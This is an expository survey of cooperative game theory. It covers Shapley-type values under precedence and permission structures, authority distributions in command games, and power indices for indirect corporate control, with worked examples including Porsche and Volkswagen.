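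Joining late can also be a disadvantage. On the chain from 1 to 2 to 3, suppose one player alone earns 0, any two earn 2, and all three earn 3. The only admissible order is 3, 2, 1, so player 2 gets 2 and player 1 gets 1. The player at the top joins last, and so gets the largest share only if the last contribution is the largest, as in convex games.

Precedence constraints make more sense when the players are not people. Ay and colleagues use the precedence Shapley value to divide the information that several input variables provide about another variable, the target. The players are sets of inputs, and a set can join only after all its subsets. Suppose the inputs are two random bits and the target is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither bit alone provides any information about the target, so the pair gets the whole bit of information. If instead both inputs are copies of the target, each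 gets half a bit and the pair gets nothing. It is reasonable for the pair to join after its members, because its share should include only the information they do not already provide.

Even in this application, the admissible orders need not be weighted equally. In *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022) study rules that give these orders unequal probabilities, and rules that divide each dividend directly. They also note that the number of admissible orders grows quickly. With four inputs there are 16 sets, including the empty one, and at least 1.5 million admissible orders.

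### A player who matters to nobody

Player 3 in the four-player example adds nothing, and no other player has to wait for him to join. If he leaves, players 1, 2 and 4 can join in three orders: 1, 2, 4; 2, 1, 4; or 2, 4, 1. Player 1 then gets ⅓ instead of ⅕, and player 4 gets ⅔ instead of ⅘.

The payoffs change because player 3 can fit into some orders in more ways than others. If the others join in the order 1, 2, 4 or 2, 1, 4, he can join either before or after player 4. If they join in the order 2, 4, 1, he can join only at the end. Adding him therefore doubles the number of orders in which player 4 completes the group of 1, 2 and 4, but not the number in which player 1 does.

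The effect has no limit. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, and there is a chain of idle superiors above player 1: player 3 waits for player 1, player 4 waits for player 3, and so on up to player $m$. The order of everyone except player 2 is fixed, and player 2 can take any of $m$ positions. Player 1 completes the pair only if player 2 comes first, so

$$H_1=\frac1m,\qquad H_2=\frac{m-1}{m}.$$

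With no idle superiors, players 1 and 2 get ½ each. With eight of them, player 1 gets only a tenth.

Algaba and colleagues call a player irrelevant if the player and all the player's superiors add nothing in any admissible order. They propose an axiom, irrelevant player independence, under which removing the irrelevant players leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged. The axiom is hard to object to, because irrelevant players neither produce anything nor help anyone who does.

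The axiom leads to the hierarchical solution, which ignores everyone outside $S$ when it divides the dividend of a feasible coalition $S$. If $\ell_i(S)$ is the number of admissible orders of $S$ alone that end with player $i$, the payoff is

$$\tilde H_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\ell_i(S)}{e(S)}\,\Delta(S),$$

where the sum runs over feasible coalitions and the dividends $\Delta(S)$ take only feasible subcoalitions into account. The precedence Shapley value divides the same dividends, but uses orders of all the players.

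Algaba and colleagues show that the hierarchical solution is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity, irrelevant player independence, a payoff of 0 for irrelevant players, and a weaker form of hierarchical strength that applies only if the project needs every player. Algaba and van den Brink later found that the payoff of 0 follows from the other axioms. If there is only one irrelevant player, for example, removing that player changes neither the total nor the others' payoffs, so the player must get 0 by efficiency. Their argument for several irrelevant players also uses linearity.

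Another way to remove the influence of irrelevant players is to keep the average over orders but change the weights. Suppose the next player to join is chosen at random from the remaining players whose subordinates have all joined. In the four-player example, player 1 completes the group only if player 2 comes first and player 4 then comes before player 1. This has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, with or without player 3. In the example with the chain, players 1 and 2 get ½ each, however long the chain is. Irrelevant players therefore matter because every admissible order gets equal weight, not because the orders are restricted.

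### Three views of an idle superior

The conjunctive permission value gives a different result again, because players 1 and 2 now need permission from their superiors instead of having to join before them. The payoffs in the four-player example are:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Players 1, 2 and 4 if player 3 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence Shapley value | ⅕ | 0 | 0 | ⅘ | ⅓, 0, ⅔ |
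| Hierarchical solution | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓, 0, ⅔ |
| Conjunctive permission value | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Under the conjunctive permission value, player 3 gets a quarter because he can veto players 1 and 2. Under the precedence Shapley value, he gets nothing, but his presence still shifts money from player 1 to player 4. Under the hierarchical solution, he gets nothing and has no effect on what the others get.

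The same arrows describe different situations under these rules. Algaba and van den Brink point out that in a chain of command, the top player belongs to every nonempty coalition that can act under the permission rule. Under precedence constraints, the top player belongs only to the grand coalition, and the bottom player belongs to every nonempty feasible coalition. The choice of rule should therefore depend on whether player 1 needs player 3's consent or player 3 needs player 1's work.

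### Replacing strength with another measure of position

When a project needs every player, the hierarchical solution divides the payoff in proportion to hierarchical strength. Algaba and colleagues show that almost any other measure of position can take its place. Let $p_i(S)$ be a number that describes player $i$'s position in the part of the hierarchy inside $S$. These numbers only have to add up to more than 0. The corresponding rule is

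$$H^p_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{p_i(S)}{\sum_{j\in S}p_j(S)}\,\Delta(S).$$

Each such rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, linearity, irrelevant player independence and $p$-strength, which requires payoffs proportional to $p$ if the project needs everyone. The proof starts with the unanimity game on a feasible coalition $S$. Players outside $S$ are irrelevant, so we can remove them. The project needs everyone who remains, so $p$-strength and efficiency determine the payoffs. Linearity extends the result to all other games.

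Algaba and van den Brink construct a parallel family for permission structures by dividing the dividends of the conjunctive restricted game in the same way. The axioms are efficiency, linearity, $p$-strength and two others:

- Inessential player independence: if some players and all their subordinates are null players, removing them leaves the other payoffs unchanged.
- Predecessor necessity: payoffs stay the same if the worths change so that a player adds nothing without a particular direct superior.

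In a unanimity game on $T$, predecessor necessity lets us add the superiors of $T$'s members to the necessary players one at a time. Once they are all included, everyone else is inessential, and $p$-strength determines how the necessary players divide the payoff. If $p$ is the same for everyone, the result is the conjunctive permission value.

The choice of $p$ makes a large difference even in the four-player example. The last row of the table uses a simple measure that gives each player 1 point, plus 1 for each direct subordinate:

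| Measure of position | Precedence constraints: players 1 to 4 | Permission structure: players 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | ⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Hierarchical strength | ⅓, 0, 0, ⅔ | 0, 0, ⅗, ⅖ |
| 1 plus the number of direct subordinates | ¼, ¼, 0, ½ | 1/7, 1/7, 3/7, 2/7 |

With hierarchical strength in a permission structure, player 3 gets more than half without producing anything, while players 1 and 2 get nothing, although their work is necessary. The hierarchy affects this calculation twice, first by giving player 3 a veto and then by giving him a larger share of the dividend that the veto lets him claim.

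The theorems do not help to choose a measure. Algaba and colleagues argue that if a project needs everyone, the players are equal in the game, so only their positions can justify different payoffs. This does not show that payoffs should differ or be proportional to a particular measure of position. Even a measure that gives 1 to the alphabetically first player and 0 to everyone else would have its own uniqueness theorem. Using a measure designed to describe influence, such as the beta-measure, to divide money requires a separate argument.

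### Priority without restrictions

A player can have priority over others without limiting what they can do or when they can join. For example, a secured creditor is entitled to be paid first, but this does not stop other creditors from working together. *The Priority Value for Cooperative Games with a Priority Structure* (Béal, Ferrières and Solal, 2020) therefore lets every coalition form and keep its full worth. The priority value divides each coalition's dividend equally among the members over whom no other member has priority.

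In the four-player example, player 4 has priority over player 2, so players 1 and 4 get ½ each. Player 3 has no influence because he is not in the coalition that produces the dividend. The priority value satisfies an axiom that says removing a player does not change the payoff of anyone that player has priority over. A lower-ranking player therefore gets only what they could have had without the higher-ranking players.

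If every pair of players is ranked, the priority value equals the precedence Shapley value, because the players can join in only one order, from the lowest rank to the highest. For bankruptcies, Béal and colleagues define the worth of a group of creditors as what remains after paying the creditors outside the group who have priority. If 100 dollars are available for claims of 60, 80 and 50 dollars, in that order of priority, the creditors get 60, 40 and 0 dollars. This is the usual outcome of strict priority, and it seems more natural than paying a bricklayer nothing.

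### Departments within divisions

Dividing players into separate groups can also limit the order in which they join. In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed counting only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. A player's average marginal contribution over these orders is the Owen value.

Suppose three voters decide by majority, and voters 1 and 2 form a group. Voter 3 can then come first or last, but not between them:

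| Order | Decisive voter |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

The second voter to arrive always decides the vote, so the payoffs change from ⅓ each to ½, ½ and 0. By forming a group, voters 1 and 2 raise their combined share from ⅔ to 1.

Forming a group can also reduce its members' combined share. If the vote has to be unanimous, the last voter to arrive is decisive, and the same four orders give the voters ¼, ¼ and ½. The group gets only half because it counts as a single player against voter 3. This is a plausible prediction if the group negotiates through one representative, but not if each member can still hold out separately.

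With groups, unlike with precedence constraints, reversing an admissible order always gives another admissible order. So no player has to come late, and a player whom every project needs always gets a positive share.

Winter extended the idea to nested groups in 1989. In a company, for example, all members of a division join consecutively, as do all members of each department within it. *Graphs and (Levels of) Cooperation in Games* (Tejada and Álvarez-Mozos, 2018) combines such levels with a communication network, because citizens belong to cities, regions and countries but trade and communicate across these boundaries. The paper's Myerson levels value first limits each coalition's worth to what its connected parts can earn, then applies Winter's value to the restricted game.

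In their example, a proposal needs the support of players 1, 2 and 4, of players 1, 2 and 5, or of players 3, 4 and 5. Everyone communicates through player 1. Players 3, 4 and 5 form a department, and this department and player 2 form a division. Player 1 is outside the division. The levels reduce the number of orders from 120 to 24. The payoffs with and without each restriction are:

| Restrictions | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Players 4 and 5, each |
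|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.133 | 0.217 |
| Network only (Myerson value) | 0.467 | 0.217 | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| Levels only (Winter's value) | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Both (Myerson levels value) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.208 |

With the levels alone, player 1 joins either before or after the whole division. The department can win without player 1, so player 1 is never decisive. Adding the network makes player 1 indispensable, so player 1 is decisive whenever the division joins first, which happens in half the orders. Player 2 gets nothing with or without the network, because she can join only before or after the whole department and not between its members, where she would be most useful.

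The Myerson levels value is the only rule that satisfies component efficiency and three other axioms:

- Myerson's fairness holds for links between two members of the same lowest-level group.
- If either of two such members leaves their groups at every level, the other's payoff changes by the same amount.
- Each group gets in total what it would get if it were a single player.

A version based on the Banzhaf value gives the players in the example ½, 0, ⅛, ¼ and ¼, which add up to more than the available payoff of 1.

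Under all these rules, the order in which players join affects who gets credit for a coalition's worth, but not the worth itself. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* lets the worth depend on that order too. This would suit a project in which doing the same tasks in a different order changes the quality of the result.

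## How is authority measured when several superiors command together?

In a permission structure, superiors can stop a player from acting, but they cannot make the player act. In real organizations, superiors also give orders, and some orders require several of them to act together. For example, a board of directors can instruct a chief executive by majority vote, though no single director can. *On authority distributions in organizations* (Hu and Shapley, 2003) models such cases by giving each member of an organization a separate simple game, in which a coalition wins if it can command that member. These games determine each member's share of the authority.

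### Boss sets and approval sets

Two kinds of coalitions of other players matter for a player $k$:

- A boss set can decide for $k$, whatever $k$ wants.
- An approval set cannot force $k$ to do anything, but its consent is enough for $k$ to act if $k$ wishes.

Adding more of the other players to a boss set always gives another boss set. The winning coalitions in $k$'s command game are the boss sets, and the coalitions made up of $k$ and a boss set or an approval set:

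$$\mathcal W_k=\{S: S\text{ is a boss set}\}\cup\{S\cup\{k\}: S\text{ is a boss set or an approval set}\}.$$

One can also recover the boss sets and approval sets from the command game. A coalition without $k$ is a boss set if it wins, and an approval set if it loses on its own but wins when $k$ joins.

Players range from free agents, who take orders from nobody and need nobody's approval, to cogs, whose own wishes never make a difference. Players need not be people, and Hu and Shapley note that money and physical assets are usually cogs. They also stress that command games depend on the issue, since an employer who can give orders at work cannot tell employees how to vote in an election.

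In an example organization of three players, player 1 has to follow any majority of the three, player 2 has to obey player 1, and player 3 needs player 1's approval but takes orders from nobody.

| Player | Smallest coalitions that can command the player | Boss sets | Approval sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {2, 3} | {2}, {3} |
| 2 | {1} | {1}, {1, 3} | none |
| 3 | {1, 3} | none | {1}, {1, 2} |

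### Authority over people with authority

The Shapley–Shubik index of each command game shows how much power everyone has over that player. Hu and Shapley put these indices in a matrix $P$, with one row for each player's command game:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\[2pt]1&0&0\\[2pt]\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives ⅓ to each player because player 1 follows the majority. The second gives everything to player 1, whom player 2 has to obey. In the third row, players 1 and 3 are equally necessary.

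One could measure a player's authority by adding up the player's column, but this would make power over player 2 count as much as power over player 1. Player 2 has only one vote out of three on what player 1 does, whereas player 1 can command player 2 alone. It seems better to weight each row by the authority of the player it belongs to, but these weights are what we are trying to find. The authority distribution $\pi$ is therefore the solution of

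$$\pi=\pi P,\qquad \pi_1+\pi_2+\pi_3=1.$$

In the example, this means

$$\pi_1=\tfrac13\pi_1+\pi_2+\tfrac12\pi_3,\qquad \pi_2=\tfrac13\pi_1,\qquad \pi_3=\tfrac13\pi_1+\tfrac12\pi_3.$$

The second equation makes player 2's authority a third of player 1's, and the third makes player 3's two thirds of player 1's. The authorities of players 1, 2 and 3 are ½, ⅙ and ⅓, respectively.

One can also reach this result by starting with any distribution and updating it repeatedly, as Karos and Peters (2015) explain in *Indirect control and power in mutual control structures*. In each round, every player passes their authority to the players who have power over them, in the proportions given by their row. Someone who has power over their own decisions keeps part of it. Starting from equal shares, the first rounds are:

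| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.111 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.204 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.151 | 0.323 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The step is repeated because power over someone is worth more if that person has power over others. Once the shares stop changing, each player has as much authority as their power over themselves and the others justifies.

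The shares do not always settle. If player 1 obeys player 2, player 2 obeys player 3, and player 3 obeys player 1, unequal shares circulate forever, although equal shares are the only solution of the equation. Hu and Shapley call this organization unrealistic.

If all members have the same command game, as in a legislature whose majority decisions bind everyone, all the rows are identical. The authority distribution is then the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index.

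### The same result from a single game

Instead of updating shares, we can take the Shapley value of a single game. We pick one of the three players at random, with probabilities equal to their authority, and define a coalition's worth as the probability that it can command that player. The coalition {1, 2} can command players 1 and 2, so it is worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac16=\tfrac23$. {1} is worth ⅙, {2, 3} is worth ½, {1, 3} and the grand coalition are worth 1, and all other coalitions are worth 0. The Shapley value of this game is again ½, ⅙ and ⅓.

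*Authority Measure for Opinion Dynamics* (Milchtaich, Peretz and Tsodikovich, 2024) uses this description to characterize a slightly more general version of the authority distribution with three axioms: efficiency, symmetry and a version of Young's marginality condition based on a player's marginal contributions to the averaged game.

The marginality axiom already uses authority to weight the command games. The theorem is therefore a good argument for using the Shapley value once one accepts this weighting, but not for the weighting itself. Using the Banzhaf value instead gives the players shares of 0.481, 0.194 and 0.325 of the total authority, so the choice between the two values makes little difference here.

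### A boss who answers to nobody

Suppose player 1 is a free agent, player 2 must obey player 1, and player 3 must obey player 2. The rows are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Starting from equal shares, the distribution becomes (⅔, ⅓, 0) after one round and (1, 0, 0) after two. Player 1 ends up with all the authority because it passes none on.

This happens even if subordinates can refuse orders. Suppose players 2 and 3 each act only if they and their direct superior both agree. The rows for players 2 and 3 are then (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½). Each keeps half of their authority in every round, but their shares still shrink towards 0, so the authority distribution is again (1, 0, 0).

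The conjunctive permission value, by contrast, gives each player in the chain ⅓ if only player 3 is productive. The two results are compatible because the permission value divides a product, while the authority distribution does not depend on who produces what. A worker at the bottom of the chain can have no authority over anyone and still demand a share of the profit by refusing to work, so using the authority distribution to set her pay would be a mistake.

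Hu and Shapley also consider a second kind of power, where a coalition wins if it can command the entire organization with the help of the players it commands along the way. If nobody can be made to act against their will, only the grand coalition can do this, so each of $n$ players has a power of $1/n$. In the chain with approvals, the distribution is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) instead of (1, 0, 0). They use this second measure for the power of citizens to institute a government, and the authority distribution for administrative power, which a president generally has more of than a voter.

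The top player's authority falls quickly if she needs someone's approval. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2009), in *Measuring influence in command games*, illustrate this with what they call the Confucian model of society. A man obeys the king, and the man's wife and child obey the man. The king should respect his people, which could mean several things:

| Whose approval the king needs | King | Man | Wife | Child |
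|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one of the three | 12/17 | 3/17 | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| Any two of the three | 6/11 | 3/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| All three | 4/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The man, wife and child have equal power over the king, but the man has three times as much authority as the wife or the child. They pass all their authority to him because he commands them.

### Two bosses

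The equation no longer has a unique solution if two players are free agents, meaning that they answer to nobody. Suppose players 1 and 2 are free agents, and player 3 obeys them only when they agree. Player 3 then has no authority, but the equation allows any split of authority between players 1 and 2, because neither passes any on to another player.

In general, according to Milchtaich and colleagues, the distribution of authority is unique exactly when every two autonomous groups overlap. A group is autonomous if its members' decisions never depend on what outsiders want. When the distribution is unique, there is one smallest autonomous group, and only its members have positive authority. If two autonomous groups don't overlap, Milchtaich and colleagues see no meaningful way to compare the authority of someone in one with that of someone in the other.

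Starting from equal shares would give an answer, but the answer would depend on how many followers each boss has. In the example, players 1 and 2 would end up with ½ each. If player 3 obeyed only player 1, player 1 would get ⅔ and player 2 would get ⅓. This may be a sensible way to compare two independent bosses, but it requires assuming how much authority everyone has at the start.

Small changes in the rules can also have very large effects. If player 1 needs player 2's approval and everything else stays the same, player 2 has all the authority. Player 1 can still block player 3, but this gives player 1 no authority because player 3 has none.

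### Counting only direct superiors

A less extreme measure is the beta-measure, which René van den Brink and Peter Borm introduced in 2002. They start with a directed graph in which each player $i$ has a weight $\delta_i$. In the corresponding digraph game, a coalition earns the weights of those members whose direct superiors all belong to the coalition. The weight $\delta_i$ is therefore the dividend of the group formed by player $i$ and $i$'s direct superiors, and the Shapley value splits it equally among them. If $s_j$ is the number of $j$'s direct superiors, the beta-measure is

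$$\beta_i=\frac{\delta_i}{s_i+1}+\sum_{j:\ i\to j}\frac{\delta_j}{s_j+1},$$

where the sum runs over $i$'s direct subordinates. This equals the local permission value if each player independently produces their own weight.

The beta-measure is also the result of a single round of passing authority. If every player needs the approval of all direct superiors, each row of $P$ gives equal shares to the player and those superiors. Multiplying the weights by this matrix gives exactly the formula above, so $\beta=\delta P$. The authority distribution is what remains after many rounds, if the shares settle. In a chain of three players, the shares of the total are:

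| Measure | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-measure, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Conjunctive permission value, equal output | 11/18 | 5/18 | 2/18 |
| Authority distribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The beta-measure is more useful than the authority distribution for rankings. In a sports competition, one can draw an arrow from the winner of each match to the loser. Each team splits its one point equally between itself and the teams that beat it, so a win is worth ½ against a team with no other defeats, but ¼ against a team with three defeats in total. If team A beats B and C, and B beats C, the scores are 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3. The authority distribution would give everything to A, so it could not rank B above C.

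### Influence without orders

In Grabisch and Rusinowska's model, each player is inclined to vote yes or no, and an influence function turns every possible combination of inclinations into a combination of decisions. A player is a follower of a coalition if, whenever its members all have the same inclination, the player makes the matching decision.

An influence function matches a set of command games if each coalition's followers are exactly the players it can command. For example, if everyone follows a single guru, the guru is a free agent and the others are cogs. If nobody influences anyone, all players are free agents and the authority distribution is not unique. If everyone decides against their own inclination, no set of command games matches. The grand coalition can always command every player in a command game, but here it has no followers, because nobody would vote yes even if everybody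 wanted to.

An influence function also describes what happens when a command game leads to no decision. Suppose the king needs everyone's approval and wants to vote yes, but the child is opposed. The king could abstain, vote no or follow his own inclination. Abstaining and voting no lead to the same followers, so command games cannot distinguish between them. If the king follows his own inclination, the approval requirement is meaningless because he always does what he wants.

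Grabisch and Rusinowska's framework does not cover conflicting orders, although they call it more general than command games. Hu and Shapley give the example of a private who must obey both a captain and a colonel. No influence function can make the private a follower of both, since the captain and the colonel could want different things.

The entries of $P$ can be interpreted as measures of influence. In the three-player organization, player 1 follows the majority. Suppose the number of players who share player 2's inclination, counting player 2, is equally likely to be one, two or three. Player 1 then votes as player 2 wants with probability ⅔ and the opposite way with probability ⅓. The difference, ⅓, is player 2's index in player 1's command game. If every combination of inclinations is equally likely instead, the probabilities are ¾ and ¼, and the difference is the Banzhaf value of ½.

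Influence can also run along the links of an undirected network. Milchtaich and colleagues show that a player's authority is proportional to their number of links if everyone in a connected network adopts the majority opinion among their neighbours, and "no" in a tie. On the line 1-2-3, the players' authority is ¼, ½ and ¼. The position value gives them the same shares when players 1 and 3 must be connected to earn a total of 1.

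Passing authority repeatedly differs from letting people influence each other repeatedly. Suppose the three players in the first organization vote in several rounds, and each votes yes if those who voted yes in the previous round can command that player. After three rounds, the votes no longer change. Players 1 and 2 then vote yes if player 1 and at least one other player originally wanted to, and player 3 votes yes if players 1 and 3 both originally wanted to. Computing the authority distribution from these final voting rules gives players 1, 2 and 3 shares of ⅝, ⅛ and ¼, instead of ½, ⅙ and ⅓. The original distribution therefore understates player 1's influence on the final outcome.

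## Who controls a company through chains of shareholdings?

Shareholders normally have a right to share in the company's profits and to vote on its decisions. They receive profits in proportion to their shares, but a majority of the votes can decide everything. Each company therefore has a command game, like those in the previous section, in which a group of shareholders wins if it has enough votes.

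How much power a 49% stake carries depends on who owns the rest:

| Other shareholders | Shapley–Shubik index of the 49% shareholder |
|---|---|
| One with 51% | 0 |
| Two, with 49% and 2% | ⅓ |
| Fifty-one with 1% each | 49/52, or about 0.94 |

In the last case, the large shareholder can join in any of 52 positions. It is decisive in 49 of them, when between 2 and 50 small shareholders have already joined.

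A shareholder's claim on profits can differ even more from its voting power when one company owns another. In an example from Karos and Peters, company A owns 80% of company B, and C owns the other 20%. C also owns 40% of A, and D owns the remaining 60%. C is entitled to 20% of B's profits directly and to 40% of A's 80%, which makes 52%. But D has a majority in A, and A has a majority in B, so D controls both companies even though C has a larger claim on B's profits than D does.

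### Removing the companies

Gianfranco Gambarelli and Guillermo Owen proposed the first general method for chains of shareholdings in 1994. They distinguish companies, which have shareholders, from investors, who do not. For each company, the method produces a voting game among only the investors. *Indirect control and power* (Bertini, Mercik and Stach, 2016) applies the method to two real groups of companies.

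If no company owns part of itself through others, one simply replaces each company's vote with the decision of its own shareholders. In the example, B does what A wants and A does what D wants, so the game for B has D as its only decisive player. For larger networks, Gambarelli and Owen do this with polynomials. Suppose a company acts if shareholder 1 and at least one of shareholders 2 and 3 agree. If each shareholder $i$ independently agrees with probability $x_i$, the company acts with probability

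$$x_1(x_2+x_3-x_2x_3).$$

If shareholder 1 is a company controlled by investor 4, $x_4$ replaces $x_1$. If an investor appears twice in a product, $x_i^2$ becomes $x_i$, because the investor's two votes always agree. One can then see which groups of investors win and apply any power index.

The method can fail to give a unique answer when companies own each other in a loop. In one of the two groups, HealthChem owns all of Medallion, Medallion owns 10% of HealthMed, and HealthMed owns part of HealthChem. The investors Speiser and Baker each own 45% of HealthMed. They also own shares in HealthChem, as do small shareholders, whom the model treats as one investor. HealthMed and either Speiser or the small shareholders together hold a majority of HealthChem. Without HealthMed, a majority requires all three investors.

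Speiser and Baker together control all three companies, since they can outvote Medallion at HealthMed, and HealthMed and Speiser can then control HealthChem. What Speiser can control alone depends on who is already in charge. If his people run Medallion, its 10% stake gives him 55% of HealthMed. Control of HealthMed then gives him control of HealthChem, which lets him keep Medallion. If his opponents run all three companies, he cannot gain control of any of them. The same is true when either Speiser or Baker acts with the small shareholders.

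Each of these three coalitions could therefore count as winning or losing, so Bertini and colleagues list eight possible reductions. In two of the eight, Speiser wins alone but loses when the small shareholders join him. If extra votes can never make a winning coalition lose, those two are excluded and six remain. In one of these six, Speiser and his combined opponents both win, which cannot happen in practice.

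Yves Crama and Luc Leruth proposed a way round this in 2007. The companies in the loop start with random votes and update them repeatedly, and the average outcome becomes the worth of the coalition. Each of the three doubtful coalitions then has a worth of ½, and the Banzhaf values of Speiser, Baker and the small shareholders are ⅝, ⅜ and ⅛. This is a reasonable estimate for an outsider who does not know who runs the companies, but it leaves out the most important fact for someone who does.

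### Keeping the companies as players

Karos and Peters treat companies and investors alike as players. They start by recording, for each coalition $S$, the set $C(S)$ of players that it controls directly. They then add indirect control in rounds. In each round, the coalition can also use the votes of the players it controlled in the round before:

$$C^1(S)=C(S),\qquad C^{k+1}(S)=C\bigl(S\cup C^k(S)\bigr).$$

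The procedure stops after at most as many rounds as there are players. The result is unique, even if there are loops, because the procedure counts only control that a coalition can build up from its own votes. Speiser alone controls nothing, but Speiser and HealthChem together control Medallion, then HealthMed, and finally HealthChem itself. The procedure therefore still counts the advantage of already running a company, but assigns it to the company as a separate player.

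The final step measures power. Let $w_k(S)$ be 1 if $S$ directly or indirectly controls player $k$, and 0 otherwise. If $\varphi_i(w_k)$ is player $i$'s Shapley–Shubik index in this game, the Karos–Peters index is

$$\Phi_i=\sum_{k\in N}\varphi_i(w_k)-w_i(N).$$

The sum adds up the player's shares in controlling everyone. The last term subtracts 1 if some coalition controls the player. Unlike the authority distribution, the index does not pass these shares on repeatedly.

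It is the only index that satisfies five axioms:

- Null player: a player who never helps to control anyone, and whom nobody controls, gets 0.
- Constant sum: the players' indices add up to the same total in every control structure.
- Anonymity: the players' names do not matter.
- Transfer: if two control structures gain exactly the same control relations, each player's index changes by the same amount in both.
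- Controlled player: a player who controls nobody, but whom some coalition controls, gets −1. If two players contribute equally to control over others and only one of them is under anyone's control, their indices differ by 1.

The first two axioms imply that the total is always 0, because everyone gets 0 if nobody controls anybody. The first four allow a large family of indices, which can weight control differently depending on the size of the controlling coalition and on whether the controlled player belongs to it. The fifth sets all these weights to 1. The exact numbers therefore depend on a choice of scale, and the axioms do not show, for example, that controlling one company makes up for being controlled by someone else.

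### Porsche and Volkswagen

Karos and Peters apply their index to the ownership of Porsche and Volkswagen before mid-June 2013. The Porsche families had 90% of the votes in the holding company Porsche SE, and Qatar had 10%. Porsche SE had 50.7% of the votes in Volkswagen, the German state of Lower Saxony had just over 20%, Qatar had 17%, and smaller shareholders had the rest. Volkswagen owned all of Porsche AG.

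Controlling Volkswagen took more than a simple majority because important decisions required 80% of the votes. This gave Lower Saxony a veto. Porsche SE and Lower Saxony together had only about 71%, so they also needed Qatar to reach 80%. Karos and Peters leave out the smaller shareholders.

The families, Qatar and Lower Saxony together control Porsche SE in the first round, Volkswagen in the second and Porsche AG in the third. The smallest coalitions that control each company are:

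- Porsche SE: the families alone.
- Volkswagen: Qatar and Lower Saxony with either the families or Porsche SE.
- Porsche AG: Volkswagen alone, or either of the coalitions that control Volkswagen.

The Shapley–Shubik indices of these three games give the following result:

| | Families | Qatar | Lower Saxony | Porsche SE | Volkswagen | Porsche AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in controlling Porsche SE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
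| Share in controlling Volkswagen | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Share in controlling Porsche AG | 1/30 | 7/60 | 7/60 | 1/30 | 7/10 | 0 |
| Subtracted for being under control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Karos–Peters index | 1.12 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.88 | −0.30 | −1 |

The three investors have positive indices because they help to control companies and nobody controls them. Porsche AG has an index of −1 because it loses 1 for being controlled and controls nothing itself. Volkswagen also loses 1, but gains 0.70 for its power over Porsche AG. Porsche SE owns most of Volkswagen but gains only 0.12, because its votes are useless without the support of Qatar and Lower Saxony, and because the families can direct how it votes.

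The families' share in controlling Volkswagen seems too low. It is a fifth of Qatar's because the index treats the families and Porsche SE as substitutes that could compete for the same role, although Porsche SE cannot act against the families. The Gambarelli–Owen method removes Porsche SE and gives the families, Qatar and Lower Saxony ⅓ each, which better describes who can block a decision at Volkswagen.

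Karos and Peters discuss a similar problem, in which a player controls three companies through a fourth. If the fourth is a real company, the player gets 2½ and the fourth company gets ½. If it is only a mailbox company, they suggest leaving it out, which gives the player 3. The index therefore depends on a judgement about which companies can act for themselves, and ownership data are not enough to make that judgement.

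By this index, the families were also more powerful at the end of 2007, when they scored 2, than in 2012. In 2007 they alone controlled Porsche SE, which owned all of Porsche AG, while no group of the main investors controlled Volkswagen. By 2012, Porsche SE had a majority in Volkswagen, but the families had to share control of Porsche AG with Qatar and Lower Saxony.

Leaving out the smaller shareholders makes a large difference. Bertini and colleagues include them as a single player with 12.3% of Volkswagen. Porsche SE and Lower Saxony can then reach 80% with either Qatar or these shareholders. Qatar's index falls from 0.53 to 0.17, and Lower Saxony's rises from 0.53 to 0.70, because the smaller shareholders can replace Qatar but not Lower Saxony. Neither treatment is quite right, since thousands of small shareholders would rarely all vote the same way or all abstain.

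### Other power indices

One can replace the Shapley–Shubik index in the Karos–Peters formula with another power index. Stach, Mercik and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregated Power Indices for Measuring Indirect Control in Complex Corporate Networks*, try ten replacements on the group with Speiser and Baker. These are the results for the three investors under the original index and four of the replacements:

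| Index in the formula | Speiser | Baker | Small shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Banzhaf, scaled to add up to 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Johnston | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Public Good | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Shift | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The Johnston index gives one point to each winning coalition with at least one indispensable member, and the indispensable members split it equally. The Public Good index counts the minimal winning coalitions each player belongs to, which are winning coalitions that would lose if any one member left. The shift index counts the same way but leaves out any minimal winning coalition that would still win if a weaker player replaced a stronger member. Leaving these out reverses the order of Speiser and Baker.

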